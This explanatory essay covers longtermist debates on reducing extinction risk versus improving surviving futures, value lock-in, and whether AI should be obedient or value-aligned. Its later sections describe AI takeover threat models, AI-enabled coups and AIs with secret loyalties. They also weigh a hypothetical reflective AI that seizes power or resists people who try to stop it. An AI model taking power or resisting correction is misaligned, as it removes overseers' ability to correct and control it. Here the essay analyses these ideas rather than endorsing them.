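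MacAskill and Trammell find the argument about badly run worlds stronger, because they aren't sure how closely computing efficiency is linked to risk and value. But nobody has measured how closely bad government this century is linked to poor use of the galaxies, either. Lukas Gloor, who commented on Trammell's essay in 2022, often used this kind of reasoning but wasn't sure it had ever produced a useful conclusion.

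### Would anyone take our place?

The value of human survival also depends on what would happen without us. Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans died out but other species survived, one of them would more likely than not build a civilisation. If a pandemic that killed everyone left a 60% chance of an equally valuable replacement civilisation, preventing it would save only 40% of the long-term value it seems to. In their model, the possibility of replacement makes S higher than people usually assume.

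They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no life from Earth did. Suppose that aliens would use half of the resources we could reach if we didn't exist, and that if both civilisations exist, they split that half evenly. Suppose also that both would achieve 10% of the best possible value per unit of resources.

Without humanity, the region is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With an ordinary human civilisation, it is worth 0.1, so our survival adds 0.05 rather than 0.1. If humans used their three-quarters of the resources perfectly, the region would be worth 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775. Aliens therefore halve the gain from surviving but reduce the further gain from perfecting our future by only a quarter, from 0.9 to 0.675. F, which measures the difference humanity makes, falls from 10% to 0.05/0.725, or about 7%. (The formula in the *Supplement*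 leaves out the resources that humans lose to aliens, and gives 7.7%.)

All this assumes that the replacements would use resources about as well as we would. Human survival would be worth more if aliens were likely to create a world full of suffering in our place.

### How likely is survival?

The 0.8 in the example was only an illustration. MacAskill gave more recent estimates in May 2026, replying to Hutchinson (2026) in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* He put the chance that an event before 2100 will prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars at less than 1%, reasoning that an AI that disempowered humanity would itself almost certainly spread into space, and that if a pandemic wiped out humans, another species would probably replace them.

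MacAskill also thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that humans survive beyond 2100 is above 50% and perhaps 80% or more. Supporting everyone alive today takes about one ten-trillionth of the solar system's resources, so humans would survive even if only a few AIs had a slight wish to keep some of them around.

But these estimates don't give a value for S. If humans survived on a small reserve while AI filled the galaxies with worthless objects, that would count as a failure to survive in MacAskill and Trammell's sense. S depends largely on how likely such a takeover is, and people disagree widely about that. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), part of an online debate about survival and flourishing, one voter put the chance of "doom" within 20 years at about 0.5%. Another put the chance of extinction within five years above 50% unless people did more to prevent it. If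 we treat these as the total risk and set F at 0.1, flourishing is about 1,800 times as large a problem as survival for the first voter and at most 9 times as large for the second.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives reasons to doubt a common argument for a high risk of AI catastrophe, which begins with the claim that power would help AI systems achieve almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

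Thorstad examines informal arguments for this stronger claim and mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concludes that neither establishes it. But rejecting an argument for high risk doesn't show that the risk is low. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that a language model, asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is good evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about how a far more capable system would act. In the 2025 thread, Tremlett warned that a model's statements may not reflect its goals.

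If Thorstad is right and S is higher than many people think, there is less to gain from removing the remaining risk, and flourishing becomes relatively more important.

### Is flourishing more neglected?

MacAskill and Trammell expect work on survival to attract more money as people notice the danger, because most people don't want to die. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. A 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of all roughly 340 million Americans dying would prevent 340,000 deaths on average, which is worth $3.4 trillion by that standard. MacAskill and Trammell think this figure shows how much support there could be, though they don't expect anyone to spend that much. They see no comparable demand for using other galaxies well, or for making a future under misaligned AI somewhat better.

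Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, puts the number of people working specifically to make a near-best long-term future more likely at about ten. The post, by a blogger who now works at Forethought, assumes a 10% risk of extinction, a 10% chance of a near-best future given survival, and a value of 1% for all other surviving futures. On these figures, removing the whole risk of extinction is worth about as much as raising the chance of a near-best future from 10% to 11.2%. (The post gives an increase of 1.9 percentage points, which doesn't follow from its assumptions.)

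The count of ten leaves out a lot of relevant work. OllieBase, a commenter in the 2025 thread, pointed out that environmentalists, libertarians and nearly every other political movement want to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that they mostly assume the world will keep working much as it has for 50 years, and that few people are planning for a time when very capable AI is everywhere. Both points seem right. Many people work to defend democracy, but MacAskill and Trammell note that few work on preventing military coups carried out with AI. In 2026 MacAskill estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities still devoted 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentrations of human power through AI.

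Some work may also be neglected because other people would oppose it. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, worried that many attempts to improve the future are close to zero-sum, because if utilitarians gain another 5% of the universe, everyone else loses 5%. This is a good objection to competing for galaxies, but not to helping groups bargain or think carefully before making permanent decisions.

### Must survival last?

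Some critics object that surviving until 2100 isn't enough. If the risk of extinction remained at 0.2% a year, the chance of lasting another 100,000 years would be about e^−200, which is practically zero. On this view, humanity needs existential security, a lasting reduction in risk, and may be much further from it than a figure of 0.8 for S suggests.

MacAskill replies that a low chance of lasting, the *q* in the derivation, reduces the value of raising S and the value of raising F equally. That is correct, but it doesn't address work to raise *q* itself. If *q* is 0.5 and S is 0.8, raising *q* to 1 would double the expected value of the future, while removing all risk this century would increase it by only a quarter. MacAskill and Trammell exclude this option by assuming that nobody can affect *q*.

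MacAskill suspects that work on long-term risk would look more like work on flourishing, for example by making human decisions wiser. A critic answered that settling other planets could also greatly reduce the risk and needn't make anyone wiser. MacAskill cites Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, as technology makes people immune to many disasters and settlements spread out. Even a 50% chance of reaching such a state would make humanity's expected lifespan very long. But if the worlds that people rescue this century are unusually dangerous, they may be less likely to reach that state.

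### What do we owe people now alive?

Human extinction this century would kill more than eight billion people. The S and F model leaves out these deaths because eight billion lives are a tiny part of the total value when it is summed across the far future. Many people would object that we owe it to those alive today not to let them die, and that the number of possible future lives doesn't reduce this duty. In the 2025 thread, Tremlett also defended working on survival, arguing that most moral views recommend it, though not all, and that no other proposal for shaping the far future has such wide support. Tremlett was uneasy about shaping the future in more specific ways, because ideals that seemed harmless a century ago would often seem bad now.

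These are good reasons to give survival extra weight, but they don't apply equally to everything that raises S. Preventing a pandemic protects living people, while preventing a takeover that leaves everyone comfortable but wastes the galaxies' resources mostly affects the far future. Some work on flourishing also protects living people, such as work to prevent a permanent dictatorship. If survival has such wide support, governments have their own reasons to fund it, which is partly why MacAskill and Trammell expect flourishing to remain more neglected.

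Zach Groff, a voter in the same thread, thought a surviving civilisation would probably have positive value, though "not robustly so". For less optimistic people, the duty to protect those alive today could conflict with concern for the far future.

### Should we just maximise the chance of an acceptable future?

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses this kind of model to argue against Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi let *P* be that probability and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. For an action *x* and a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the resources, the action's total effect is

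(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. Maxipok works well if actions with the greatest total effect also have nearly the greatest existential impact.

They then describe a case in which the two terms conflict. New bioweapons give small terrorist groups a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make an authoritarian society permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If survival without this government is worth 1 unit, the expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government's existential impact is +0.01, its trajectory impact is −0.05 and the total is −0.04, yet under Maxipok the government is the better choice.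 It would be worthwhile only if the original risk were above 5%.

The example shows that reducing existential risk can make the future worse on balance, if institutions can last that long. But it doesn't show how often this happens, and Bostrom proposed Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can have exceptions. So MacAskill and Assadi's case also depends on their arguments that the future's value isn't all-or-nothing.

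Widening the definition of an existential catastrophe would remove some of the conflict, but only in name, since someone would still have to choose between preventing pandemics and improving institutions. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which could cover missing 90% of the attainable value. On that definition, much of the work that MacAskill and Trammell classify under F already reduces existential risk. But permanently losing 5% of the future's value is hardly "drastic", so the world government example would remain a problem.

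Another defence of Maxipok is that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe eventually fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation originating on Earth survives. That rule wouldn't favour preventing AI takeover, because the AI would be such a civilisation. So anyone who fears a takeover for its long-term effects already accepts that something short of the end of civilisation can permanently affect the future.

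Instead of Maxipok, they recommend focusing on "grand challenges", which are events where the decisions people make around them could change the expected value of life originating on Earth by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks, but also questions such as what rights digital minds should have.

### The 2025 debate

Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, invited Effective Altruism Forum users to debate this choice from March 17 to 23. Participants marked on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed that, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to improve the futures in which "we" survive. "On the margin" meant where the next talented person or funder without a preference would do the most good. *Best of*, the organiser's summary of the week, shows the final vote as an image, without a written tally.

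The vote would be hard to interpret even with exact figures, because a footnote defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth. If AI killed every human and then spread through space, that wouldn't count as extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore saw nearly all work on existential risk from AI as a way of improving futures in which "we" survive, so he disagreed with the statement. William Kiely ignored the footnote and agreed fairly strongly. So two people who wanted more work on preventing AI takeover could vote on opposite sides.

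Tremlett considered counting a takeover by AI with no moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could agree on what the question meant.

The comments show more clearly where participants disagreed. Buck, one voter, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Moorhouse leaned towards improving the future, partly because extinction as defined in the footnote was far less than 1% likely this century. Others feared that the future would contain too much suffering for survival to be a clear gain. In *jackva's quick takes*, a forum user objected to the whole exercise because few projects predictably affect only survival or only the quality of the future. The objection applies well to much work on AI, though some projects, such as deflecting asteroids or writing laws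 for digital minds, mainly affect one or the other.

### Why longtermists changed their focus

By May 2026, Hutchinson thought that longtermists had become much less focused on human extinction than a decade earlier, and more worried about risks such as a small group gaining extreme power. Hutchinson wanted to know whether this change had happened for good reasons.

One possible reason is that aligning AI looks easier than some people expected, since language models understand human requests fairly well. Another is that AI progress has been gradual enough for ambitious people to see that controlling powerful AI would be useful, but perhaps too fast for governments to adapt. Hutchinson also thought the US government was less respectful of the separation of powers, and more opposed to AI safety laws, than one might have expected at this stage.

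The fragility of value is less likely to explain a recent change in people's views. Hutchinson recalled people already arguing in the late 2010s that the gap between ordinary survival and utopia might be much larger than the gap between extinction and ordinary survival. People who had known that argument for years had no new reason to change their minds, though it may since have reached more people.

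Social factors may also have contributed. Turmoil at OpenAI made the struggle for power among AI companies more vivid, and concern about concentrated power is easier to share with people who don't think about the distant future. Tobias Häberli, a commenter, doubted that there had been a steady decline and remembered more discussion of positive long-term visions a decade ago than two or three years ago.

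MacAskill agreed that priorities had shifted and cited a survey from a February 2026 summit on existential security. Respondents ranked areas by where they would send a highly capable person who could work on anything. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on reasoning and decisions tied for third with governance after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can), and biological risk came fifth. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those at the summit. If they were typical, misaligned AI had fallen from first priority to second.

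MacAskill also compared a less than 1% chance that something stops life from Earth spreading to the stars with a more than 50% chance that some event by 2100 meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. These probabilities alone don't determine which problem is larger, because the events could differ greatly in how much they change the future's value. A 60% chance of an event that lowers the future's value by 1% reduces its expected value by 0.6%, about the same as a 0.5% chance of losing everything.

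Hutchinson eventually gave risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but still suspected that most attempts to shape the distant future would have no lasting effect.

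## Can choices made this century, including the values given to AI, settle how good the future is?

The main objection to work on improving the future is that its effects won't last. Later generations may undo a reform, or they might have made it anyway, so after a few thousand years it could make no difference. The effects of extinction do last, and *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* uses existential catastrophes as its clear example of present events with lasting effects. If nothing else has lasting effects, longtermists should work on survival, however far surviving futures fall short of the best.

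### How long would a difference last?

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models attempts to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The value of an attempt depends on four factors:

- Importance: how much better the world is, at any given time, in the target state than out of it.
- Tractability: how much people can raise the probability of reaching that state.
- Persistence: how long the world would stay in it.
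- Complement persistence: how long the world would otherwise have stayed out of it.

Complement persistence, or how long the alternative would have lasted without the action, is easy to overlook. If a country would have abolished slavery fifty years later anyway, a campaign that brings abolition forward makes only fifty years' difference, even if abolition then lasts forever.

Tarsney models washing out with "exogenous nullifying events", after which today's actions no longer make a difference. A later catastrophe could undo a successful effort to ensure humanity's survival, or a new intelligent species could make up for a failed one. Similarly, a revolution could reverse a political reform, or a later movement could achieve a reform that failed at first. If such events happen at a constant average rate *r* per year, the probability that an action's effect still exists after *t* years is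 e^(−*rt*). At one event per thousand years, that probability is 37% after a thousand years and about 0.005% after ten thousand.

In Tarsney's main model, humanity settles space at a constant speed in all directions, so the number of stars it uses grows with the cube of time. Ignoring details such as the edge of the Milky Way, the value of a lasting difference is proportional to the integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) over all future time, which is 6/*r*⁴, where *r* is the rate of nullifying events. If these events are ten times rarer, the difference is therefore 10,000 times as valuable. With a constant population on Earth, it would be only ten times as valuable.

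Tarsney asks whether $1 million spent on preventing extinction could do more good than $1 million spent on vitamin supplements, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. He makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point, and $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. The money therefore raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10^−14.

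If eight billion people always live good lives on Earth, the increase is worth 0.00016 healthy years annually, so it would have to last about 60 million years to match the vitamins. Suppose instead that people immediately start settling the Milky Way at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star, Tarsney's figure for a fairly modest kind of settlement. If a hundred billion stars are spread evenly through a sphere 130,000 light years in radius, the increase would have to last only about 9,000 years on average.

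Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. Tarsney's example concerns extinction because that is easiest to quantify, but the model also covers changes in values and institutions. Few political institutions have lasted 2,000 years, and work on them will have little long-run value unless something makes nullifying events far rarer in politics than they have been.

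### Does fear of AI takeover already answer the objection?

In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that anyone who fears an AI takeover for its long-term effects must already think that a human civilisation would be better than an AI one. MacAskill and Assadi make the same reply to defenders of Maxipok. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think that people can judge which of those civilisations would be better but can't judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

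A sceptic could answer that human futures resemble each other much more than they resemble AI futures. MacAskill replies that human futures also differ enormously in value. That may be true, but people also need to know which ones are better. It is much easier to predict that an AI making worthless objects would waste the galaxies than to predict which of two governments would lead to a better civilisation a billion years later. MacAskill's reply works against someone who thinks only extinction has predictable long-run effects, but not against someone who thinks a few large differences are predictable and most others aren't.

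MacAskill thinks that fully answering the objection requires finding events whose effects could easily have gone otherwise, will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the future's expected value. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, comments that the essay gives no argument for the part about predictability. That is slightly too harsh, because MacAskill does explain why a dictatorship would probably make the future worse. But most of the essay is about whether effects would last, which doesn't help someone who can't tell good effects from bad ones.

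Tarsney also thinks ignorance is a bigger obstacle than lack of power. Someone who knew the exact chances of every consequence of every action could write instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it all. Actual experts can predict far less. Tarsney cites research by Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of political forecasts fell close to chance, but stayed above it, about five years ahead.

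### What is lock-in?

Forethought's essay takes its definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Under this definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Values become locked in globally when all powerful people or AIs hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt others.

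Choices made this century could settle how good the future is even if society keeps changing afterwards. For example, if one country becomes dominant after building superintelligent AI, its government might change many times, but its rise to dominance could still determine which values eventually prevail.

MacAskill nevertheless prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning very long-lasting effects from an event that could have gone differently. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in some of the most important cases the rulers could change society but never want to. There is also no sharp line between large and small reductions in uncertainty. MacAskill found that "lock-in" confused readers of earlier drafts, and worries that the word makes people underestimate how much they can do.

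MacAskill and Assadi judge lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but *Beyond Existential Risk* defines lock-in more strictly, as civilisation entering, or being drawn towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. A looser definition would make lock-in more likely but each case less important.

### How could values stop changing?

History gives little reason to expect that values will become permanent. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical blog post, identifies three contentious claims in MacAskill's earlier book: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity tends to give way to rigidity. MacAskill answers the appeal to history with the example of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always ends up in one slot. The example shows only that change can end, and an argument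 that it will end has to explain what would stop it.

Until now, people who wanted to control the future have died, failed to pass on their exact values, and left their institutions to others. AGI could change this. A government that dominated the world and wanted its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then put that AGI in charge of police and military robots. The government could store copies in many places so that no single accident would destroy them all. It could also reload an original copy to check whether the goals of the AGIs on duty had shifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AIs were trained to do.

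This requires a reliable way of giving an AGI a goal, which nobody has yet. A faithful copy also preserves the original's blind spots, and it might have no sensible answer to questions its makers never imagined. But an institution that interprets its founding rules badly can still last a very long time.

Immortality would remove another cause of change, the death of rulers. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep the same people in power.

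Even rulers who die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose makers choose what they want, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who controlled these choices would need no secret police, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. Even a free society could stop its own moral progress this way. Science is said to advance one funeral at a time, as younger scientists with better ideas replace older ones. If moral progress works similarly, it could end once each generation makes sure that the next one agrees with it.

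People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make it impossible for any evidence to weaken their faith, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irreversible. People who aren't extremists might do this too, since they could face strong social pressure to make themselves permanently incapable of accepting views that most people find abhorrent. These choices would matter most if the people who made them then held power for millions of years.

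### What would stop outside events from upsetting a plan?

Rulers who know exactly what they want can still lose power to a rebellion, a foreign army, a natural disaster or a new invention. MacAskill expects these dangers to shrink. A civilisation that has discovered nearly everything it can will face no more upheavals from new technology, and advanced AI could foresee most disasters and prevent most mistakes.

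Concentrated power would remove competition between states. A world dictator might still reflect deeply or give up power, so dictatorship wouldn't settle the future completely. But dictators usually want to keep their power, and they never have to listen to anyone who disagrees. The people most likely to become dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictatorship would also prevent groups with different moral views from gaining by trading with each other. These are MacAskill's best reasons for thinking that at least one kind of lasting effect is predictably bad.

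Even without a single ruler, power could stop changing hands if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that defence would have this advantage between star systems. An attacker would have to send forces across many light years, knowing only where its targets had been years earlier, and the defender would probably see them coming. A cloud of dust around the system could destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light, and the defender could threaten to ruin whatever the attacker hoped to seize.

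The first owners could then keep their stars indefinitely. If stars went to whoever arrived first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would own nearly everything, and an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Settlement could begin soon after AI starts to speed up technological progress, because a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would probably be enough to send small, fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and every other galaxy within reach.

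A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, a forum post about MacAskill's essay, objects that no culture could stay dominant across many star systems, because messages travel no faster than light and distant settlements would diverge culturally. This is a good objection if the settlers are people like us. But if each settlement has its own copy of the same AGI enforcing the same constitution, it doesn't need messages from home to maintain the shared culture.

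Even if borders stay secure, knowing who first owned a galaxy does little to help us predict how its inhabitants will use it a billion years later, unless something also keeps their values from drifting. MacAskill accepts that ideas could still spread if territory never changed hands.

### Could a short-lived advantage become permanent?

People could begin to lock in their power before any of these technologies exist. In MacAskill's example, a world government that can secure its position for only ten years uses that time to secure another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

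The result depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. Suppose the regime has a 90% chance of surviving each stage. If every stage lasts ten years, its chance of surviving a thousand years is less than 0.003%. If each stage instead lasts twice as long as the one before, 27 stages cover more than a billion years, and the regime has about a 6% chance of surviving them all. If the risk of failure also halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Tarsney's model assumes a constant rate of nullifying events, so it doesn't cover cases like the last two.

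MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States could turn out to have succeeded in this way. If their country is the first to build superintelligence, and the later world order includes AI-enforced institutions based on their liberal ideas, the constitution they wrote in 1787 will have helped shape the whole future.

There is plenty of evidence that people in power will try to entrench their values. The Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. MacAskill also mentions purges by Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. But Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and Pol Pot's less than four, so these examples are better evidence of the wish to entrench power than of the ability to do it. The case for lock-in rests on new technology, most of which depends on AGI. When MacAskill's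 essay appeared in August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100.

### Will a third of the uncertainty disappear?

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean. His estimate is a personal judgement, not a calculation, but the size of the fall and its causes can be tested separately.

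The part about causes follows fairly easily from the view that most surviving futures are poor. If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* the average value given survival, learning whether humanity survives would remove *S*(1 − *S*)*F*² from the variance. Suppose *S* is 0.8, and a surviving future has a 7% chance of being worth 0.9 and is otherwise worth 0.01. That knowledge would then remove only about 2% of the variance, because most surviving futures are worth hardly more than extinction. In the model where value is the product of five independent factors, it would remove about 6%. So if the variance falls by a third, most of the fall must come from something else. Someone who thinks that nearly all surviving futures are about equally good should instead conclude that most of the fall comes from learning whether humanity survives.

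The size of the fall is much harder to support. In the example with two kinds of surviving future, and ignoring extinction, the variance would fall by a third if the world of 2100 had an 18% chance of being promising, with a 38% chance of a near-best future, and an 82% chance of being a world where such a future was practically impossible. Decisions made within a lifetime would then have practically ruled out near-best futures in about four cases out of five. The mechanisms make this possible, but no evidence favours a fall of a third over one of a tenth or a half.

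Variance can also fall without anyone having had an opportunity to steer the result, as it might if the outcome depends on which country happens to make a breakthrough first.

### Should AI obey people or have good values?

The values of AI systems are perhaps the clearest example of something people are choosing now that could last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill said he expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions as they come to trust AI advisers, especially where they have no strong views. These systems will have a lot of discretion, and a handful of companies, or even a few people inside them, are deciding how the systems use it.

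MacAskill distinguishes three main approaches to making AI safe. Value-alignment means the AI wants to do good. Corrigibility means it accepts correction by humans, whatever else it wants. Control means it can't do serious harm even if it tries, for example because other AIs are watching it. Developers can combine these approaches, but they sometimes have to choose how much weight to give each.

An obedient AI lets people correct their mistakes, including mistakes about what the AI should value. It also makes a takeover by AI less likely and gives researchers more time. But it will serve whoever gives the orders. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that MacAskill draws on, warns that AI systems could be loyal to a single leader or have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could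 refuse to help. An army of perfectly obedient robots would remove that obstacle. One remedy is to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, but such an AI is no longer simply obedient.

Developers could train an AI to work out what is good and act on that, revising its views as it learns, instead of giving it a fixed list of values. MacAskill thinks this is easier to get right. An AI that reasons about ethics in a slightly mistaken way may correct its reasoning, but one with a slightly mistaken moral view will probably try to protect that view. A reflective AI might also give better advice and so help people make better decisions. If it did take over, it might leave humans a flourishing society on Earth and do something worthwhile with the rest of the universe.

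MacAskill admits that the hope for a better takeover is limited. If developers fail so badly that an AI seizes power, they have probably failed to give it good values too. A reflective AI could also reason its way to a terrible conclusion and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

Suppose training AI for obedience leaves a 5% chance of a takeover that makes the future worthless, and the future is otherwise worth 8% of the best feasible future on average. The expected value is then 7.6%. Suppose training for reflective values instead raises the chance of a takeover to 10%, but a future after takeover is worth 5%, and better moral advice from AI raises the value of human-run futures to 10%. The expected value is then 9.5%. It falls to 7.7% if the advice makes no difference, and to 7.2% if a future after takeover is also worthless. On these invented figures, the case for reflective values depends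 mostly on whether people would take good moral advice, which Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves doubt.

MacAskill doesn't expect companies to build such AIs. They want models that judge predictably, stay close to accepted opinion and avoid controversy, and fear of losing control is another reason for them to discourage independent moral thought. He also expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so that the companies can keep the profits from AI labour. If they do, the fact that these systems don't ask for rights won't be evidence that they are content, and early decisions about owning them could affect most of the minds that ever exist.

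People could also rely on AI too little. MacAskill thinks this is the more likely mistake in important decisions, because governments may distrust AI or be slow to buy it. Ordinary users could still delegate too much. For example, a society could let chatbots shape its opinions while its officials negotiated over space without AI's help.

### What could people do now?

MacAskill and Assadi suggest two broad strategies: changing when lock-in happens, usually by delaying it, and improving what gets locked in. Delay is attractive when nobody knows the right answer, as with the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other galaxies.

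MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But each renewal gives everyone a reason to spend heavily on gaining influence before the deadline, and a government that has become strong enough in the meantime may ignore the deadline.

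Rules for space could prevent a lead on Earth from becoming permanent. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured most of it could outgrow all its rivals without a war. Since 2015, US law has allowed citizens and companies to own resources they extract from asteroids, and it is unclear which private uses of space would violate the Outer Space Treaty. MacAskill suggests restrictions that begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, or a clause in a new treaty requiring international agreement for claims beyond the solar system. Few people would oppose such a clause today, because few expect it to matter.

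Governments could limit the concentration of power by buying military AI from several suppliers, having more than one branch of government oversee it, and securing it so well that even a company's senior executives couldn't misuse it. Slowing AI progress would delay many decisions at once. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to slow down if progress became very fast, since an economy that doubles every six months would threaten their own positions, but each would fear that the other was cheating.

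AI could also help people reason about these questions. MacAskill suggests developing AI fact-checkers and policy advisers, setting up an independent agency to rate models by whether they improve their users' judgement, and having donors fund research by AI systems on humanity's long-term prospects as soon as the systems are good enough.

One of MacAskill's arguments, by contrast, favours concentrating power. In the product model, the average value of the future rises from about 3% to 17% if all five factors always have the same score, as they might if one person made every decision. That person could score 28% lower on every factor and still match the average result of many separate decision-makers. MacAskill finds this intriguing but wouldn't act on it without much more investigation, given the terrible record of centralised power. Because its factors can't be negative, the model also leaves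 out the main danger, which is that a dictator could make the future far worse than extinction.

### Would any of it work?

MacAskill and Trammell write that if the case for work on flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. Foundations can pay for protective equipment against pandemics or for research on AI alignment without anyone else's agreement, but laws about digital minds or other galaxies require governments to cooperate, and some people will oppose those laws out of self-interest. Many of the decisions will also come late, when AI can do most of the thinking and early work may have become irrelevant. New fields take years to produce results, and MacAskill and Trammell think these neglected areas look better if AGI is at least three years away than if it is closer.

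A plan works only if every stage succeeds. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of getting a clause about other galaxies into a treaty, the clause has a 30% chance of still being in force when settlement begins, and a clause still in force has a 10% chance of changing how people divide up space. The plan then has a 0.6% chance of success. If success would raise the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 11% of the value of the best future, and the chance of survival is 80%, the campaign does as much good in expectation as reducing the risk of extinction by about 0.05 percentage points. That would be an enormous achievement for a small group, but only if the campaigners know which clause would help. If the clause were as likely to make the division worse by the same amount, the campaign's expected value would be zero.

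MacAskill and Trammell also argue that problems that seem at all tractable rarely differ hugely in tractability. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10% of an ordinary problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress, and a problem ten times more tractable would need only one doubling for a complete solution. The argument is reasonable for problems where people can tell whether they are making progress, but it is less reassuring about the distant future, where effort might have no lasting effect or the wrong one.

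They put more weight on experience. A decade ago, they were very sceptical that anyone could reduce the risk of AI takeover, and there was almost nowhere to work on it. Research and new organisations have since made it a field with dozens of places to work. This is encouraging, but researchers studying AI takeover can now test their ideas on systems that resemble the ones they worry about, whereas nobody can run a small trial of how to divide up the galaxies. MacAskill and Trammell do hope that rules for mining asteroids will set useful precedents.

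### What if people fix the wrong ideal?

Any method for making good values permanent would also work for mistaken ones. MacAskill points out that to people in power, it can seem morally reckless not to lock in their values, because fascists or communists might take over later. Fascists and communists can use the same reasoning to justify locking in their own values.

Overconfidence makes the problem worse. Suppose a group's ideal society has a 10% chance of being a near-best future, while more reflection and bargaining would give the world a 30% chance of reaching one. The group should wait, but if it wrongly believes its ideal has a 50% chance, it will think waiting is reckless.

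A viatopia is a society on course for a near-best future that nobody has yet identified. One candidate is a "long reflection", in which people face little risk or urgency while they decide how to use most of the universe's resources. Another is a "grand bargain", which would divide those resources among groups with different values. MacAskill leaves open whether either would be a viatopia. A grand bargain could waste nearly all of the resources if no group had the right values. A long reflection would need to stop anyone from seizing power or claiming other star systems while everyone else was still thinking.

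Postponing permanent decisions for centuries to allow time for reflection would require rules that no ambitious government could change, probably enforced by AI. Making those rules would itself be one of the permanent decisions that the reflection was meant to postpone.
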